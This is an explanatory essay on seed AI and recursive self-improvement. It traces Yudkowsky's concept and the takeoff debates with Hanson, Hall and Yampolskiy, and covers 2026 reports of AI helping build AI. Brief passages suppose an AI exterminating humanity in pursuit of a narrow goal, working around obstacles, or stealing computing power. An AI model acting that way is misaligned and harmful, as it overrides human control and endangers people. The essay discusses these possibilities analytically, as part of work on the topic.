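# Seed AI and its role in extrapolating human values

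## What is a seed AI?

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself, starting from modest general intelligence. Recursive self-improvement means that a system's improvements make it better at improving itself further, so a weak first version might grow, like a seed, into something far more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, coined the term in the late 1990s and built much of his early research around it. In 2004, having already described seed AI in some detail, he proposed that such a system work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, and act on the answer.

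### The ideas behind it

The idea of a seed AI builds on the work of the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (reprinted by Gizmodo). His argument begins with a machine that already surpasses its makers, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to begin much earlier, with a machine far less intelligent than they are.

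The word "superintelligence" has largely replaced Good's term. It means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a chess program doesn't qualify, even if it easily beats the world champion.

Theorists often describe the goals of such a machine with a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number. The agent tries to make this number as high as possible. If it is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. For example, an action with a 30 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70 per cent chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 3, so the agent prefers it to a certain outcome worth 2. The numbers need not reflect human welfare. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) discusses a sceptic's example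 in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware to do so, exterminating humanity along the way.

"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's name for an AI that reliably benefits humans, even after it has rewritten itself. Much of the difficulty is in keeping the AI beneficial through those rewrites. He applied the term to AIs that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to whatever those AIs might later become. So he ruled out any safeguard that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Such a safeguard might work very well for a while but would fail as the AI improved.

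### Where the term comes from

The term "seed AI" goes back at least to 7 September 1998, when Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, told the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, about a half-finished design document. The document had a section headed "Seed AIs" and an alternative title, "The Art of Seed AIs". It was prompted by Max More, a philosopher from the same circle, who was sure that human-level AI would arrive at some point but doubted that drastically superhuman AI would follow at once. In a second message, *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that he had begun to write down the properties of a seed AI that bore on More's doubt, and had realised that they needed a page of their own.

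Yudkowsky gave his plainest definition fourteen months later, in an argument on the same list. When a member named Rob Harris compared seed AI with the evolution of life, Yudkowsky (1999) objected in *Re: AI* on 24 November that he himself had invented the term, and that it meant an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses its new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either exhausts the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology. Harris answered that a philosophy list had discussed "seed AI" about eight months before, and that he had taken it for a flashy name for artificial life. In *Re: seed AI* on 26 November, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he had published the term more than eight months earlier, as the 1998 messages confirm,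 but that artificial life researchers might have reinvented it with a different meaning.

Around the same time, Yudkowsky turned the idea into a project. His *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) called for a seed AI "initially dumber than human" that would redesign itself until it passed human ability. (By "Singularity" he meant the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence.) He aimed for 2010, and preferably 2005, because he thought AI had to arrive before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity. He named Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, as the best existing example of a seed AI. Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could modify them. It had produced promising results in game-playing and computer chip design.

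Neither date held. After the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note declaring much of the document obsolete. He had dropped the plan for an open-source AI industry because a better understanding of seed AI might let a private team build one with fewer resources. He was very confident in that period, and in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) introduced a new version of the 1998 document with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

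*General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in 2001 and set out the theory of mind behind *Creating Friendly AI*. The fullest published account is the paper Yudkowsky wrote in 2002.

### The definition of 2002

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

For a seed AI, self-understanding means being able to follow its own program from its purpose down to its instructions and back up, which takes more than a stored description of itself. Yudkowsky called this kind of understanding "holonic", after Arthur Koestler's "holon", something that is both a whole in itself and part of a larger whole. For example, a programmer can store a stack of items as an array or as a linked list, and the code for the two looks quite different. An AI that grasps what they have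 in common has begun to understand what the code is for.

Self-modification includes changes to the AI's architecture as well as to individual lines of code. People have very little of this ability. We can think about our thoughts, but we cannot directly access our neurons or observe how we form a memory or allocate attention, let alone change how we do it. Ordinary software can be revised at every level, but only by programmers. A seed AI would understand code as a programmer does and have access to its own.

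Recursive self-improvement depends on the AI becoming partly the source of its own components, which happens as it improves them. Yudkowsky called this change "self-encapsulation". Suppose that a seed AI has rewritten the routine that searches its memory, and that the programmers then improve its reasoning. The AI can use the better reasoning to revisit the memory search and may find an improvement that it could not see before. If the new search in turn speeds up the reasoning, this completes a feedback loop. Yudkowsky cautioned that a second round of improvement need not make a third one possible, and that the secondary gains will be small compared with the programmers' contribution as long as the AI has rewritten only a few small components.

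Yudkowsky wrote that seed AI is "not a workaround that avoids the challenge of general intelligence", rejecting the common idea that a trivial program could reach genius by repeatedly editing itself. In his view, the approach becomes useful only once there is some intelligence to use. Without significant intelligence, the program would remain an optimising compiler, a tool that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Such a compiler can speed up its own code once, but running it again brings no further gain. In a message of February 2002, *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that building a seed AI would be 80 per cent building general intelligence, 10 per cent making it self-improving and 10 per cent making it Friendly.

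That estimate also shows that the term is used loosely. The message includes Friendliness among the ingredients of a seed AI, but the paper's definition doesn't mention goals, so a system with any goal could satisfy it. Keeping a good goal intact as the system rewrites itself is a separate problem. Later usage differs from the paper's in another way. LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry, written for a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, describes an AI that starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". In the 2002 paper, the early stages depend mostly on human intervention, and the starting intelligence, though low, is the hard part to achieve.

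### A complete but primitive mind

Most of the paper is about that hard part. Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's record of failure on what he called physics envy, the hope that intelligence rests on a single principle, such as logic, parallelism or learning from data. He thought intelligence was a "supersystem" of interdependent subsystems, many of which serve internal functions rather than any particular outward skill. He compared them to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the rest of the body and without which an animal can't hunt at all.

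If that is right, a builder has to include every subsystem from the start, rather than begin with one excellent subsystem and add the others over the years. Each can be crude, and together they would make up "a complete but imbecilic mind" that later work could build on. He thought that even a mind far below the human level might need a tremendous number of working parts.

He arranged the subsystems in five levels, each resting on the one below. The first is code, the programs and data structures that do for an AI roughly what neural circuitry does for a brain. The second is sensory modalities, which extract features from raw input, as vision extracts edges, and can also form mental images. The third is concepts, patterns that the mind abstracts from many experiences and can apply to new ones. The fourth is thoughts, which combine concepts into a structure for a particular occasion, somewhat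 as a sentence combines words. The fifth is deliberation, in which sequences of thoughts produce an explanation, prediction, plan or design. For example, an AI examining a small tic-tac-toe program would use its sensory level to pick out a loop and a branch, its concepts to classify them as a search through possible moves, a thought to connect that search with the program's slowness, and deliberation to plan a faster version.

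The example assumes a sense that people lack. Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a sensory modality for code, or "codic cortex", by analogy with the visual cortex. Without one, he thought, a human programmer is like a blind painter working one pixel at a time. As Yudkowsky (2000) explains in *What is a codic cortex?*, a person reading the tic-tac-toe program works out what each line should do. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track, starts to reason from a memory of what the code is supposed to do, and can miss bugs as a result. An AI with a codic cortex would perceive the code and its larger features together, up to the limits of its working memory, so a missing safety check would stand out. He suggested starting by running each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and using the results as a statistical image of what the line does.

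This cortex would only perceive code. The levels above it would judge designs and invent better ones, which is why Yudkowsky refused to credit Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, with a sense for chess. Deep Blue evaluated enormous numbers of individual positions, but as he understood it, the program did not detect patterns that recurred across them, and no higher level formed concepts from its results. Kasparov had no chess cortex either, but he had a visual cortex and extremely good concepts.

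An AI with a native sense for code could become better than its makers at programming, the skill self-improvement relies on, while it was still worse than them at most other things. The 2002 paper presents this as a possibility, and nobody had built such a component at the time.

A seed AI also needs a model of itself that it can act on. Yudkowsky explained this requirement with an imaginary AI called Aisa. He distinguished four degrees to which a model can be tied to the thing it represents. The model may let its owner register the thing, predict it, make choices about it, or manipulate it to reach a desired result. Aisa first registers when it uses a particular heuristic. It then notices that the heuristic tends to come up in certain situations and to have certain results, so it can predict its own behaviour. Next it finds that giving extra computing power to one subprocess yields useful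 kinds of thoughts, and it begins to use its self-model to control its thinking by directing power there when the situation calls for it.

Even so, Aisa might have a good model of something called Aisa without treating it as itself. Yudkowsky recalled Lenat saying that Cyc, Lenat's large database of common-sense knowledge, knows that there is a thing called Cyc and that it is a computer, but "it does not know that it is Cyc". On Yudkowsky's account, planning makes the difference. If a goal requires steps A, B and C, then A is worth doing only if B and C will follow, which depends on the planner's later decisions. Aisa can settle its own decisions but can only forecast those of a similar AI. Yudkowsky did not offer this as a test for consciousness, and self-improvement does not seem to require such a test. It does require an agent that can plan changes to itself over many steps and expect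 to carry them out.

### From small parts to the whole

Development faces what Yudkowsky called a chicken-and-egg limit. The AI is supposed to help build itself, but it has practically no intelligence until the whole supersystem works, and very little when it first does. A weak mind can understand only small pieces of any complex system, including itself. So the young AI would concentrate on small parts with "simple and clear-cut performance metrics supplied by the programmers". For instance, it might tune how quickly it retrieves a stored concept. This could be useful even at a low level of ability, because people find such tuning tedious and do it badly.

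He described the AI's progress from there on several scales, because he thought progress on one did not guarantee progress on the others. On the scale of understanding, the AI at first only transforms code without altering the algorithm, as a compiler does. Later it can change an algorithm based on simple beliefs about what the code is for. After that it can connect a measure of usefulness with a specific algorithm, so it can invent and test new ones. In the last stage it understands intelligence as the product of the whole system and can trace that concept through its own thinking down to source code, so it could design a new mental process and add it to the system. He warned at each step that an AI able to invent something new may still be unable to improve on the programmers' work.

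Another scale measures how soon the AI runs out of ways to improve itself. An AI with fixed routines runs out after applying them once. A search program finds more improvements with more computing power, but steady gains require exponentially more of it, and the program never finds a new kind of improvement. A more capable AI can always see some minor improvement to make, but only its programmers can make it intelligent enough to find new kinds. At the last stage, some of the AI's own changes make it smarter in a way that lets it see new possibilities.

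As a seed AI develops, the division of labour between it and its programmers shifts. At first, the AI adds nothing that an ordinary compiler would not. It then improves a handful of components, which is more a sign of progress than a help. In the third stage, the AI may do a significant portion of the work, but nearly all the creative direction still comes from people. In the fourth, people and AI make the same kinds of improvement, but the people are better at it or simply have more time. Yudkowsky's list stops there, but he remarked that the next two stages were obvious, parity and then an AI that contributes more than its makers, and that his field treated talk of them as taboo. After those stages comes open-ended self-improvement, in which each round of changes is enough to reveal the next and progress no longer needs programmers.

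Present-day systems are trained neural networks and do not follow Yudkowsky's architecture, but they can still be placed roughly on this last scale. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers, by the company's own account, use AI to write more than 80 per cent of the code for AI systems, and that they have to check it line by line. Yang, a researcher interviewed by the magazine, said that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and did not regard this as genuine recursive self-improvement. This arrangement resembles Yudkowsky's third stage fairly closely.

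*Milestones for GISAI*, an August 2001 message about the design in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, follows the AI up to the point where it stops using the programmers' own language and writes directly in machine code. The structure of the AI's Friendliness has to be complete by then, or by the time it shows significant creativity in modelling itself. The message treats what comes after the move to machine code as essentially the Singularity.

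### The contrast with evolution

Yudkowsky spent a good part of the 2002 paper explaining why seed AI would be nearly the reverse of evolution, though Harris and others have thought of it as a sort of evolution. He described evolution as trial and error without intelligence. Mutations are random and change the design at its lowest level. Evolution tests whole organisms, and its only standard is how earlier organisms happened to fare. It has no foresight, so a new feature can spread only if it is immediately an advantage, given the genes that are already common.

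Complex organs show how tight that constraint is. If an eye needed five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each were present in 20 per cent of a population, the chance of an individual having all five would be 0.2^5, or 1 in 3,125. The rest would get little or no benefit from the genes they carried. Evolution therefore has to build such an organ one useful step at a time, and each part has to become nearly universal before the next can depend on it.

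For the same reason, evolution cannot reorganise what it has built, as programmers routinely do when they refactor code. The genetic code uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, leaving redundancy that evolution might have used for new amino acids and so for new proteins. But reassigning even one word would alter proteins throughout the organism and almost certainly kill it, unless millions of compensating changes happened at the same time. A designer can plan several changes that are harmful separately but beneficial together, and make them all at once.

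Human ancestors evolved very complex brains before they had general intelligence, which came last as a thin layer over machinery that had evolved without it. Yudkowsky expected an AI to develop in the opposite order, starting with a primitive general intelligence and becoming complex afterwards. He expected the intelligence it had at each stage to help shape the rest of the system, including the lowest levels.

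Yudkowsky conceded that, at the simpler levels, evolution had probably put more total design effort into the brain than any programming team could hope to match, and that human minds have a long record of working. The comparison shows that a deliberate designer has options evolution lacked, but not that anybody knows how to use them to build a mind. He said repeatedly that his whole discussion of later stages assumed that problem had been solved.

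It also leaves the speed of the process open. Hominid evolution and human culture both accelerated, but Yudkowsky classed them as "weakly self-improving", because the thing that makes the improvements stays roughly constant while its products build on one another. Natural selection did not improve as brains grew, and human brains have hardly changed as knowledge has accumulated. In a seed AI, the improvements would act directly on the improver. He called this strong self-improvement and knew of no analogue in nature. But a seed AI would also start out very weak, whereas human culture began with an already powerful intelligence behind it. He concluded that the history of culture cannot show that a seed AI's early growth would be at least exponential, or that its later growth would be at most exponential.

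## Would self-improvement carry a weak system far beyond human level?

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal gives the seed AI a task that no person or committee could do, so the AI must first become far more capable than the people who built it. Whether self-improvement could take it that far depends on how much each gain in ability helps it make the next improvement.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

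Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI could reinvest by rewriting its own code, writing a successor, building a better chip factory, or earning money to rent more servers. Yudkowsky counted anything that added to the problem-solving ability available for the next round. The philosopher David Chalmers had already called the assumption behind the argument the "proportionality thesis", which holds that, among systems of a certain kind, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky thought it too early to calculate the returns precisely, but hoped that evidence could narrow the possibilities.

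Yudkowsky began with a simpler process, the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Enrico Fermi controlled k with a neutron-absorbing rod, which his team pulled out a little at a time. At each step the neutron level rose and then settled. After the last step k was just above 1, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team stopped the reaction 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky offered this as an easy case to start from and did not claim that minds behave like uranium.

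The same arithmetic applies to improvements. Suppose that one unit of improvement makes k further units possible, and that each of those makes k more possible. The total is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Small differences in k have a large effect near that threshold, and raising k from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. Someone who could measure k only to the nearest tenth might be unable to tell a modest gain from an unlimited one.

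An optimising compiler has a low k. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes such a program working on its own code. It might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would gain nothing. Its k would be about 0.15 and its total gain about 24 per cent.

Yudkowsky sorted opinions about AI by the k they imply. People who expect a "fizzle" think k is well below 1, because most interesting problems require exponentially more computing power for linear gains in performance. On this view, an effort of w yields a gain of only log(w). With w at 1,000,000 and logarithms to base 10, the gain is 6. Reinvesting that gain raises the effort to 1,000,006 and the gain to about 6.000003, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. Computer chess offers some support, since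 exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in playing strength. But chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware, so the difficulty of progress by brute force may be a poor guide to the difficulty of finding better ideas.

Yudkowsky leaned towards a k well above 1, an "explosion", and pointed to human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer than it did. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and improving software by design could be much easier or harder. The evidence counts against the steepest kind of fizzle, but it doesn't give a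 value for k.

### What the simple sum leaves out

The sum assumes a constant k, but k would probably change. Smarter systems might find improvements more easily, which would raise k, but the easy improvements would also run out, which would lower it. Suppose k starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each round. The improvements grow at first but shrink once k drops below 1, and the total comes to a little over 8. This is less than a constant k of 0.9 would give, even though k started above the threshold.

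Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines both effects in a number that works much like k. The number is the gain in research productivity from a better AI, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, an extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. As a line of research nears exhaustion, the divisor rises and the number falls towards zero. A period of self-amplification can therefore end on its own, unless a new architecture or scientific discovery creates more room for improvement.

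The sum counts rounds of improvement, so the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario the rounds are short, because the AI can rewrite its software or buy or steal computing power without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. In Burtsev's model, the time it takes to produce a successor eventually limits how much a laboratory can speed up growth by doing more research. If his number is 1.5 and a successor takes six months, an extra gain cannot double faster than about every ten months, however much research the laboratory does.

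Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that k has passed 1. A laboratory that spends more on staff and computers will advance faster whether or not its AI contributes much. A process just above the threshold may also look ordinary at first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself".

There is also no agreed unit of intelligence. The sum treats it as one quantity, but an AI might become much better at designing software without becoming better at anything else, and even unlimited growth in one narrow skill would not be enough to take it far beyond human level. The sum doesn't include a starting point either. A tenfold improvement might leave a very weak system well below people, while a much smaller one could take a system past its makers if it was already close to them. Going far beyond human level therefore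 doesn't require unlimited growth.

Unlike uranium, which cannot respond to a control rod, an AI pursuing a goal would look for ways around an obstacle. If one input became scarce, it could try to find a substitute or a cheaper supplier. Any estimate of k that assumes a passive system may therefore be too low and understate the chance of an explosion.

### One machine or many contributors

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any single machine would matter so much. He and Yudkowsky argued about "foom", their word for a generally intelligent AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. They debated it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman, and again in person in 2011.

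Yudkowsky later summarised Hanson's view as he understood it, though Hanson had not confirmed the summary. In this summary, the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, as if k were slightly above 1. It is already full of intelligent agents who invent things and reinvest the proceeds, and replacing some of them with machines would change nothing essential. In an economy of more than seven billion people, a single AI would contribute only a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science. Hanson also held that much of a mind's ability lies in the many separate facts and methods it has accumulated, and less in a clever general design. An AI could not acquire all of those facts and methods by rewriting one central algorithm.

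Hanson expected fast change, and predicted that AI could cut the doubling time of the world economy to between a month and a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about where the growth would happen, and so about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that people could never use the gains from agriculture, science or computers to build better brains, but an AI could, so its growth should be much steeper. This is a good reason not to project human growth rates onto machines. It is a weaker reason to expect a single winner, because thousands of AIs in competing companies could improve themselves in the same way.

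Burtsev shows how the whole industry could take off even if no laboratory could do so alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a k of 0.6, and each unit of improvement in one also produces half a unit in the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each unit then leads to 1.1 units in all, which puts the pair above the threshold. Such growth would complicate Yudkowsky's proposal, which relies on one system with one carefully chosen task. Superintelligence might instead come from many systems with different goals, none far ahead of the others.

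### Why earlier programs stalled

Hanson's objection concerns who would gain from the growth. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, looked at a more basic problem: every program built to improve itself had stopped improving. AI researchers had come to call the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, had listed self-improvement among the topics to study. Half a century later, programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area their makers had fixed, and the more general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

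Lenat's EURISKO, Yudkowsky's early example of a seed AI, was among the most successful of these programs. Hall thought that it and AM, another of Lenat's programs, had come closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. EURISKO could modify its heuristics, which gave it some influence over its later searches. Both programs appeared to work well at first, then stalled. Hall's explanation was that each new structure such a program finds and adds to its stock increases the number of possible combinations to search, which makes the useful ones harder to find. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, ran into the same limit.

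Hall gave two further arguments for a ceiling. The first is that a chimpanzee will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, however long it tries, and people may be under a similar limit without noticing. The second is that any learner has to favour some kinds of answer over others, and a stronger preference speeds up learning but narrows the range of things it can learn.

Hall's paper contains many arguments that critics of self-improvement can use, but Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement was possible. By the critics' reasoning, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life, since it also builds on what it has found. An individual scientist can get stuck in one way of seeing a problem, but the scientific community has shown no sign of an upper limit. If engineers can build a machine as capable as a human scientist, they can build a community of them. Hall thought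 unlimited self-improvement would have to wait for a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so the takeoff would be slower than many people feared.

He treated this question separately from speed. Extrapolating from Moore's law, he calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run 1,000 times as fast on hardware of the same price. It could then produce a human's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. It would be superhuman in one sense even if it had never improved its own design.

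Yudkowsky said in 2002 that self-editing would achieve little in a program without significant general intelligence, which would explain the stalls. The record fits his explanation but can't confirm it, because programs that lacked general intelligence don't show what one that had it would do. Hall's prediction that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers" has fared badly. He made it because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. It has since become one of the most developed, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a slow start.

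Yampolskiy reports that Hall returned to the subject in 2008 with an economic objection. Hall argued that a young AI could not compete with a company such as Intel, so it would do better to earn money with useful work and buy improved hardware and software than to improve itself. Buying an improvement still counts as reinvestment under Yudkowsky's broad definition, and he expected a rational AI to buy whatever was cheapest. But an AI that depends on suppliers can't grow much faster than they can deliver, so much of Hanson's picture would still hold.

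### Limits on computation

Yampolskiy defined recursive self-improvement more strictly. Under his definition, designing a faster type of memory counts, but buying more of the same type doesn't, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself. He collected many reasons why such a process might not work.

Some limits on self-improvement are ultimate. The speed of light and quantum noise, among other things, restrict what any computer can do. Researchers have already worked out perfect play for some problems, such as checkers, so greater intelligence can't improve on it. No program can solve certain other problems, and for a large class of hard problems, better approximate answers would probably come only from more hardware.

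Self-improvement also faces practical engineering obstacles. A change that makes a program better at chess may make it worse at poker, so the system has to decide what counts as an improvement. Nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own. Small errors that do no immediate harm are hard to detect and could build up from version to version until the system misjudged its successors or broke down. A system might also become too complex to understand itself, even if it had fully understood its first version.

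Yampolskiy sketched a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. He reasoned that if a program can rewrite itself to solve a problem, the rewriting is part of solving the problem, so the program could already solve it. But by the same reasoning, a child who will one day learn calculus can already do calculus. In practice, it matters how soon a system can solve a problem and how many resources it needs, and both can change.

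Yudkowsky had already answered a mathematical argument of this kind. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney had defined self-improvement as an increase in an isolated program's algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. He proved that this complexity could grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of rewrites. Yudkowsky accepted that this could be proved but denied that it mattered, because an AI doesn't need to raise its algorithmic complexity in isolation to invent powerful technology. An AI that reads books, runs experiments or talks to people is also not isolated.

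The reply deals with Mahoney's limit, but not with hidden errors or the difficulty of testing. Those problems would lower k by wasting some of each round's gains, but they don't rule out self-improvement. Yampolskiy conceded that present systems are probably very far from the ultimate limits, and that a system near them would still look superintelligent to us.

### Programs that rewrite programs

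EURISKO has more capable successors. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys systems that take part in their own improvement. Some revise their own outputs or train on data they generated. Others alter their "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions, and a growing number carry out AI research.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which appeared in 2025, belongs to the harness group. It is a coding agent built on a language model, and it edits its own code, including its tools and its way of working through a task. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. The Darwin version instead tests each new agent on a set of programming problems and keeps the workable ones in an archive, from which later versions can branch. Its results on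 those problems improved considerably during the experiment. Because the agent uses its programming skill to edit its own code, one improvement can in principle help with the next, but the underlying language model stayed the same throughout.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves programs that people give it. Language models propose changes, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better programs become the starting points for further changes. DeepMind used it to improve some of the software that trains Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on, and made that training slightly faster. This completes a long feedback loop, in which people chose what to improve and AlphaEvolve could benefit only when it received a newer model.

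Both systems need a test that a computer can run cheaply. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most with work that has such a test, and explain why the gains could come in short spurts. If a low-level routine already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, its speed can at most double. The parts of a system that AI does not improve also come to account for most of its cost. Suppose that training a model involves two processes of equal cost and that AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if that process became free, training as a whole would be only twice as efficient.

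### What the laboratories reported in 2026

The larger experiment is now under way at AI companies, which use their current models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit entire files. Claude wrote less than 5 per cent of Anthropic's code before the preview release of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The June report gives a figure of 80 per cent. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. The 2025 models beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

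OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced in September shows that the company's median researcher spent close to nothing on AI in February and about $600 a day by late August. Willison guessed that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

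All these figures come from companies describing their own work, and most of them measure activity. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines has not necessarily made eight times as much progress, and a researcher can spend 600 dollars a day on agents that mostly fail. Estimates of productivity gains vary widely. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. An earlier study, from 2025, found that AI made engineers less productive.

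Cunningham and his eight co-authors, all economists, tried to work out whether the loop could sustain itself. They asked when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the computing power and all other outside inputs stayed fixed. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

- the return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster;
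- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI;
- the extra capability that comes from better algorithms.

They set the return to research at 1 because, by the available estimates, algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that the effect of better algorithms on it was about 6.5. The remaining quantity then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

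Their best evidence fell short of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that period, the gain was about 9 per cent per point. Using that figure, the product of the three quantities is a little under 0.6. If we treat this as k in the simple sum, feedback would multiply progress from other sources by 2 to 2.5. That is a substantial effect, but it would not continue without more people and computers.

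This result is uncertain. The 9 per cent return is an average over 16 points, and the economists believe that the return has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the return would be over 17 per cent per point, and the condition would already hold. If the true gain was only twofold, the product would be below 0.3. Research effort may also be growing faster than the economists assumed, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests. If so, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026) in July, called the calibration very loose and a first draft, and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

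Computing power is the most obvious bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and nearly all the rest on experiments. An AI that had ideas faster would still need computing power to test them. Evidence also suggests that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in larger training runs, so better algorithms might achieve little if training runs stopped growing. The economists add that AI progress could speed up in areas where answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but remain slow elsewhere. This is a particular problem for Yudkowsky's proposal, because nobody can easily check an account of what humanity would want.

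Forecasters disagree as well. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. A group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave it 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the other two, since an AI could do all the work of building its successor and still run into diminishing returns.

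### Can a trained network be a seed AI?

None of these systems fully matches the three-part definition of 2002.

| System | Self-understanding | Self-modification | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Limited to its heuristics | Its heuristics | Some, until it stalled |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Can read the agent's code, but not the model's weights | The agent's code | Some, with a fixed model underneath |
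| AlphaEvolve | Works on the programs it receives | Only indirectly, through software for training later models | Slight, and people choose the targets |
| Laboratories' models in 2026 | Can work on training code, but cannot explain their own weights | Help to build successors | Real feedback, probably not yet self-sustaining |

Neural networks are weakest at understanding themselves. A network's abilities depend on billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training, and neither the engineers nor the network can explain what most of them do. This is the basis of an old argument that neural networks would be poor at improving themselves. Yudkowsky made a similar point about brains, which he described as "giant masses of undocumented spaghetti code" that are hard to read and even harder to edit. He expected deliberately designed software to be much easier to improve. A trained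 network is software, but nobody deliberately designed its contents, so it has much the same problem as a brain.

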